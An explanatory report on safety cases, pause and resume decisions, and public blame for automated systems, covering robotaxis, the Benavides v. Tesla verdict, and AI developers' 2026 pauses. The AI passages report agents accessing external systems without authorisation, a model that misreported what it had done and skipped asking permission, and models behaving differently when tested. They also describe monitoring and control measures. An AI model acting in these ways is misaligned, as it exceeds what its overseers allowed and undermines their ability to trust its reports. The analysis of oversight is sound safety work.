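A company that has already chosen a date for resuming service may look for evidence that supports resuming and stop when it has enough. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, given its long service record.

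Outsiders often can't catch such mistakes because they can't read the case. Companies can legitimately withhold parts of it, such as trade secrets or weaknesses that an attacker could use. But a short public summary usually gives the conclusions and leaves out the assumptions that a critic would want to check.

Independent review can help with both problems if the reviewers can examine the raw data, choose what to look at and publish unwelcome findings. A reviewer who sees only the finished document can check whether the argument is consistent, but not whether the company left out its worst results.

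The other common proposal is to state in advance when the company must withdraw the system again. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 closures a month, and its permit requires it to leave the freeway if its cars enter closed lanes at two different closures in one month. If the failure rate returns to 1 in 200, there is a 96 per cent chance that the fleet will have to leave within a month. A fleet with a failure rate of 1 in 4,000 would have to leave unnecessarily in fewer than 3 per cent of months, or about once every three years. Such a rule is useful mostly because the company agrees to it before an incident, when it has no failure to excuse.

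### The pauses of 2026

AI developers faced the same question in 2026 over agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. During testing and training, some agents accessed external systems without authorisation. In response, OpenAI and Anthropic each restricted its own work and decided for itself when to resume.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause in the company's internal use of one model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) covers the next two pauses, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* covers the one in September.

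| OpenAI's pause | What stopped | Length | What OpenAI did before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed 20 July | Staff use of a model built for long tasks | Not stated | Wrote new tests, monitored whole tasks instead of single steps, gave users more control |
| After the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face | Research use of frontier models that could run code or use internet tools | Varied; some work was still paused on 18 August | Moved each type of work to more isolated systems |
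| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Strengthened and attacked its own research systems, extended monitoring |
| From 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Had agents search for weaknesses, repaired them, cut off internet access |

In August OpenAI published more about its new safeguards than about how well they worked. Its monitoring system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence from smaller ones, but did not say how much evidence would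 be enough. It started the run on 28 August.

The September incident came about three weeks later, so the August measures had not been enough. Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI had its own agents try to defeat the new defences, and they found previously unknown weaknesses. The company says it found no easy route to the internet that would also have escaped its monitors.

That is better evidence than a list of repairs, but it does not show how many flaws remain. Two teams searching separately could provide an estimate. If one finds 10 flaws and the other finds 8, with 4 in common, the usual calculation gives a total of 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. The teams have found 14 of them, so about 6 are still undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the flaws that are easy to spot.

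OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

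Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks over the summer. It also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If so, the delay was not meant to fix a failure, and nobody can judge it by whether one recurred.

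### A failed test and a failure in public

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model did worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and had not done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. OpenAI said the decision was separate from the training pause, and it hopes to train the same base model further for later releases.

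The model failed in testing and never reached customers, much like a robotaxi that hits a dummy on a closed track. It scored worse than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI caught the regression before release and had nothing to roll back.

The July and September incidents also happened before release, but they affected people outside the company. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A closer comparison is Uber's crash in Tempe, where a prototype car killed a member of the public. A developer whose test system can reach the public needs a safety case for the test as well as the product.

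Neither kind of failure can be used to estimate how often released agents go wrong for ordinary customers. Tests often use unusually difficult tasks, which makes failures look more common than they are in everyday use. But a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which makes failures look less common. Relying on the 1,200 closures assumes that a regulator's counting does not change what is being counted, which is reasonable for a row of cones but not for a model that may behave differently when tested.

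### A safety case for training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI adopted a version of this idea on 28 September, during its pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models can develop new abilities in ways that make the models harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear plants.

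The documents would cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model and how it monitors what the model does. The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes several rules that address the usual objections to safety cases:

- Someone outside the training team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the team has to answer it.
- The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run.
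- Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.
- If a new problem could invalidate the case, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.
- A run stops automatically if staff do not respond to a priority alert in time.

The dissent report is a sensible protection against a safety case written to fit a decision, although the report's author still works for OpenAI. The pause plan sets a condition for withdrawal, but the public guidelines give no failure rate that would trigger it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not use by staff or customers. In thezvi's view, an attempt at misbehaviour should count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. UL 4600 treats near misses similarly, which makes sense because attempts are more common than successes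 and a company can learn from them sooner.

OpenAI was using safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company also says frontier training should have no live internet access for now.

Whether these reviews can stop a launch depends on the people who run them. Months before the July attack, two employees warned that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed quickly so the models could launch on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI says it takes security reports seriously. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned. In an account quoted in thezvi's *The Safety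 Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he says that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague there with experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. If he is right, OpenAI is using a method from those industries without staff who know how it can fail.

### Who gets to check

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, for example, will have six people in the company for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect what readers can judge.

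thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. METR will study one large training run, although it had proposed a broader survey. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the question a safety case audit would normally begin with. Anthropic has given METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems but has excluded details such as model designs, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

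On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common rules, since a company that pauses alone may lose ground to one that continues.

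OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

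## How the public assigns blame and what it asks for

Public reactions affect how much a failure costs a company and how long its system stays restricted. Jurors set damages, voters choose the officials responsible for permits, and customers can stop using a product. Evidence on these reactions comes from psychology experiments, opinion polls, a large jury verdict against Tesla and disputes in individual cities.

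### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to watch and step in when needed. Either driver could be a person or a machine. A car on Autopilot, for example, has a machine as its main driver and a human as its second. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it, on a scale up to 100.

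In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants in the first two studies put about 60 points more blame on the driver who swerved, whether human or machine. In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Both made a mistake in these stories, and participants blamed the human more than the machine.

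| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human when both made mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3 (a choice between hitting one person or five) | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

A machine seems to get less blame when a human shares it. In the first study, a machine that was driving received 57 points of blame when its backup was a person and 68 when its backup was another machine, although it did the same thing in both cases. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the research, reports that participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of machines do not explain the difference.

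Awad and Levine worry that juries will therefore be too lenient towards faulty software in cars that people supervise, and suggest that federal rules might work better. A 17-point gap would be a good reason to worry, but the gap in the largest study was 2.6 points. That is probably too small to change many verdicts, although it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Losing trust after seeing an error

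People can blame a machine less than its driver and still not want to use it again. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. Some used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done, and others ranked US states by number of air passengers. They could earn money for accurate forecasts, but first had to choose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own.

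The model was more accurate in every experiment. Human errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's on the student task and 90 to 97 per cent larger on the airline task. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts before choosing, 610 saw the model do better. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. In one of the four experiments that made this comparison, the effect was no longer statistically significant among those who had seen the model do better.

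Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. The researchers had described it as sophisticated, and participants in the first experiment then saw it miss by about 23 percentiles on average. But the human forecasts were further off, missing by about 27, and seeing those errors did not reliably lower confidence in the human.

People are more forgiving if they have some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), 288 participants predicted school students' results in a maths test and could choose to use a model that they knew missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose the model, compared with 76 per cent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Those who could adjust the forecasts moved them by less than 5 percentiles on average, and did better than the first group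 because more of them relied on the model. In another experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts did not lose confidence after seeing the model's errors.

A developer could therefore win back trust by adding a control that does little to improve the system. Such a control is harmless if it lets someone slightly adjust a forecast, but it can be dangerous in a car, as the Autopilot crashes after unintended overrides showed.

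The kind of mistake also affects how the public judges an AI system. People judge AI by what humans find easy and infer too much when it fails at an easy task, according to research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024). For example, almost any licensed driver knows not to drive between cones into a closed lane. A robotaxi that makes this mistake looks incompetent, even if it is much better than people at avoiding collisions at intersections, and the public may then underestimate its overall safety.

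### When one failure counts against other systems

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested whether one system's failure makes people distrust others. They ran 13 experiments, most about government benefits, with 3,724 participants. Participants typically read that an algorithm or a person in one state had miscalculated payments. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person in another state was to make the same kind of mistake.

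In a nationally representative US sample of 300 people, the second algorithm received an average rating of 4.81 and the second person 4.30. In the other experiments on this question, most differences were between a third and two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is noticeable but not very large. A group of technology workers also showed the effect.

Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people's belief that algorithms are all much alike. When they told participants that states used different contractors and that the algorithms had little in common, the difference almost disappeared. The belief can harm the people who hold it. Parents and expectant parents who read about a faulty algorithm said they would be less likely to apply for family benefits, even if they needed the money.

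One robotaxi's mistake is good evidence about the rest of its company's fleet, because the cars share their software, but much weaker evidence about another company's cars. Regulators can limit restrictions accordingly, as in California, where the freeway order applied only to Waymo. China instead tightened its rules for every carmaker after the Xiaomi crash. That makes sense if the problem is inattentive drivers, since any company's customers can stop watching the road.

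The difference between algorithms and people also disappeared when participants read that a person would make the final decision. This suggests that adding human oversight reassures the public. It may not make the system safer, because the operator in Tempe, the remote assistant in Michigan and the police officers in Detroit were all human checks that failed.

Other research finds that people judge machines more leniently. Longoni and colleagues cite studies in which people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible, and less critical of a brand when an algorithm had caused the harm. In another study they cite, an error did not reduce trust in an algorithm more than trust in a human adviser if the algorithm could learn. A company that promises to retrain its model may benefit from the belief that the model can learn, whether or not the retraining works.

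### What pollsters ask

National polls show unease about AI but give little evidence of which response people want. In early 2025, 61 per cent of US drivers told the motoring organisation AAA that they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13 per cent said they would trust one enough to ride in it. Respondents could also say they were unsure. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked US adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent chose "not far enough" and 21 per cent chose "too far".

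Neither question offers a choice between limits on use, further testing and design changes, so someone who wants stricter regulation could have any of these in mind. Both polls also came before Waymo's problems with school buses and closed freeway lanes, so they can't show the public's reaction to those failures.

A more useful poll would describe one failure and the drawbacks of each response. For example, pollsters could ask whether Waymo should stay off freeways until its cars have handled a long series of closures without a mistake, if that meant slower airport trips and more journeys in human-driven cars.

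### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Angulo and Benavides's family settled with McGee and sued Tesla. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026). In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and set compensation at $129 million. McGee was not a defendant and does not have to pay his share under the verdict (The Express Tribune, *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash*, 2025). Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million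 for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

On design, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had intended Autopilot for controlled-access highways but deliberately let drivers use it elsewhere, according to *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict*. This implies a restriction as the remedy, because McGee could not have relied on the software if it had been blocked from running on that road. Tesla's 2023 recall did not impose such a limit either.

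On marketing, they argued that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Fortune (2025). They also pointed to statements by Elon Musk.

Tesla replied that the technology had nothing to do with the crash. McGee had admitted from the start that he was at fault, and the company said he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The dispute therefore depends partly on his state of mind. Autopilot made little difference if he would have reached for the phone in any car, but its design and name helped to cause the crash if he looked down because he trusted it to stop.

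The split of responsibility fits the pattern in Awad and Levine's experiments, since the jury blamed the human more when both had failed. But the punitive damages do not seem lenient. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), jurors could award them for gross negligence only if they found conduct reckless enough to amount to conscious disregard for people's safety. They also heard evidence that no short story about a crash includes, such as expert testimony on how Tesla monitored drivers. The plaintiffs showed that Tesla had crash data it had repeatedly denied having, which their own expert had recovered, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. The jury may have been punishing Tesla for those denials as well as for the design.

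Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) presents the result as a warning that juries may not accept blaming the driver as a defence. A single verdict is weak evidence of how other juries will decide. The award also does not specify what Tesla should change. The company could restrict Autopilot to highways, improve its driver monitoring, rename it, or treat such awards as a cost of business, since $200 million is 0.02 per cent of its estimated $1 trillion value.

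### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news item based on Electrek's reporting. They want the court to reverse the verdict or at least apply a Florida limit that caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million, reducing the total award to about $170 million. If the court instead based the limit on the full $129 million in compensation, the punitive damages would already be well within it.

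Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce argue that the verdict could hold back innovative products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). A company that fears damages might limit a feature to highways, or it might delay one that would have prevented crashes.

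Tesla's appeal was still pending on 9 November, when Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that the company was again blaming the crash on the recklessness of the driver, McGee. The family maintains that Tesla misled him about Autopilot's safety.

### What cities and local groups ask for

Local demands are more specific than poll answers because they respond to particular cars on particular streets.

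| Who asked | Request | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's school district, 2025 | No Waymo cars on the road at school bus times | Restriction |
| San Francisco officials, 2023 | Gradual expansion, with more reporting of incidents | Restriction |
| Boston city councillors, 2025 | A city study first, and a human safety operator in every driverless car | Restriction and redesign |
| Some groups representing blind people | Access to driverless rides | Fewer restrictions |

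Cities often lack the power to impose what they ask for. In August 2023, California's utilities commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo expand in San Francisco, although the city's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases of robotaxis getting in its way. Less than eight weeks later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The city had complained mainly about blocked streets and interference with emergency crews, so the crash does not prove it right about everything, but a slower expansion would have put fewer cars at risk of the same fault.

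The Boston proposal would have removed the main financial advantage of a driverless taxi. Unions representing drivers supported it, partly to protect jobs. The safety concern could still be valid, but the council was deciding about employment as well as safety.

Supporters of robotaxis have interests too. Many blind people depend on others for lifts because they can't drive, and some report that human drivers refuse to carry their guide dogs. Restricting robotaxis makes them less independent. Mothers Against Drunk Driving supports automated vehicles because software can't drive drunk. Waymo has worked with several such groups on public campaigns, so their support is not fully independent of the company, but their reasons would still be valid without its involvement.

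Disabled people also disagree among themselves. Someone who uses a wheelchair and can't move to a car seat can't use a robotaxi without a ramp, and may want the vehicle redesigned before the service expands. A poll that reports one figure for "disabled people" would hide this difference.

### Whose views are missing

AAA surveys drivers, so it leaves out most blind people and everyone too young to drive. Children at bus stops and road workers face some of the risks that led to the restrictions on Waymo, but a general poll would include too few road workers to report their views separately. Many of the experiments relied on students or people who take online surveys for small payments. Dietvorst and colleagues' laboratory samples had average ages in the low twenties.

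Organised users are much easier to hear than people who don't know that an AI system affected them. Users who protested over GPT-4o quickly got OpenAI's attention. But a hospital patient may never learn that a sepsis model scored them, and someone police misidentify using face recognition may not know that software suggested their name. Without knowing this, they can't complain about the system or ask for a particular response.
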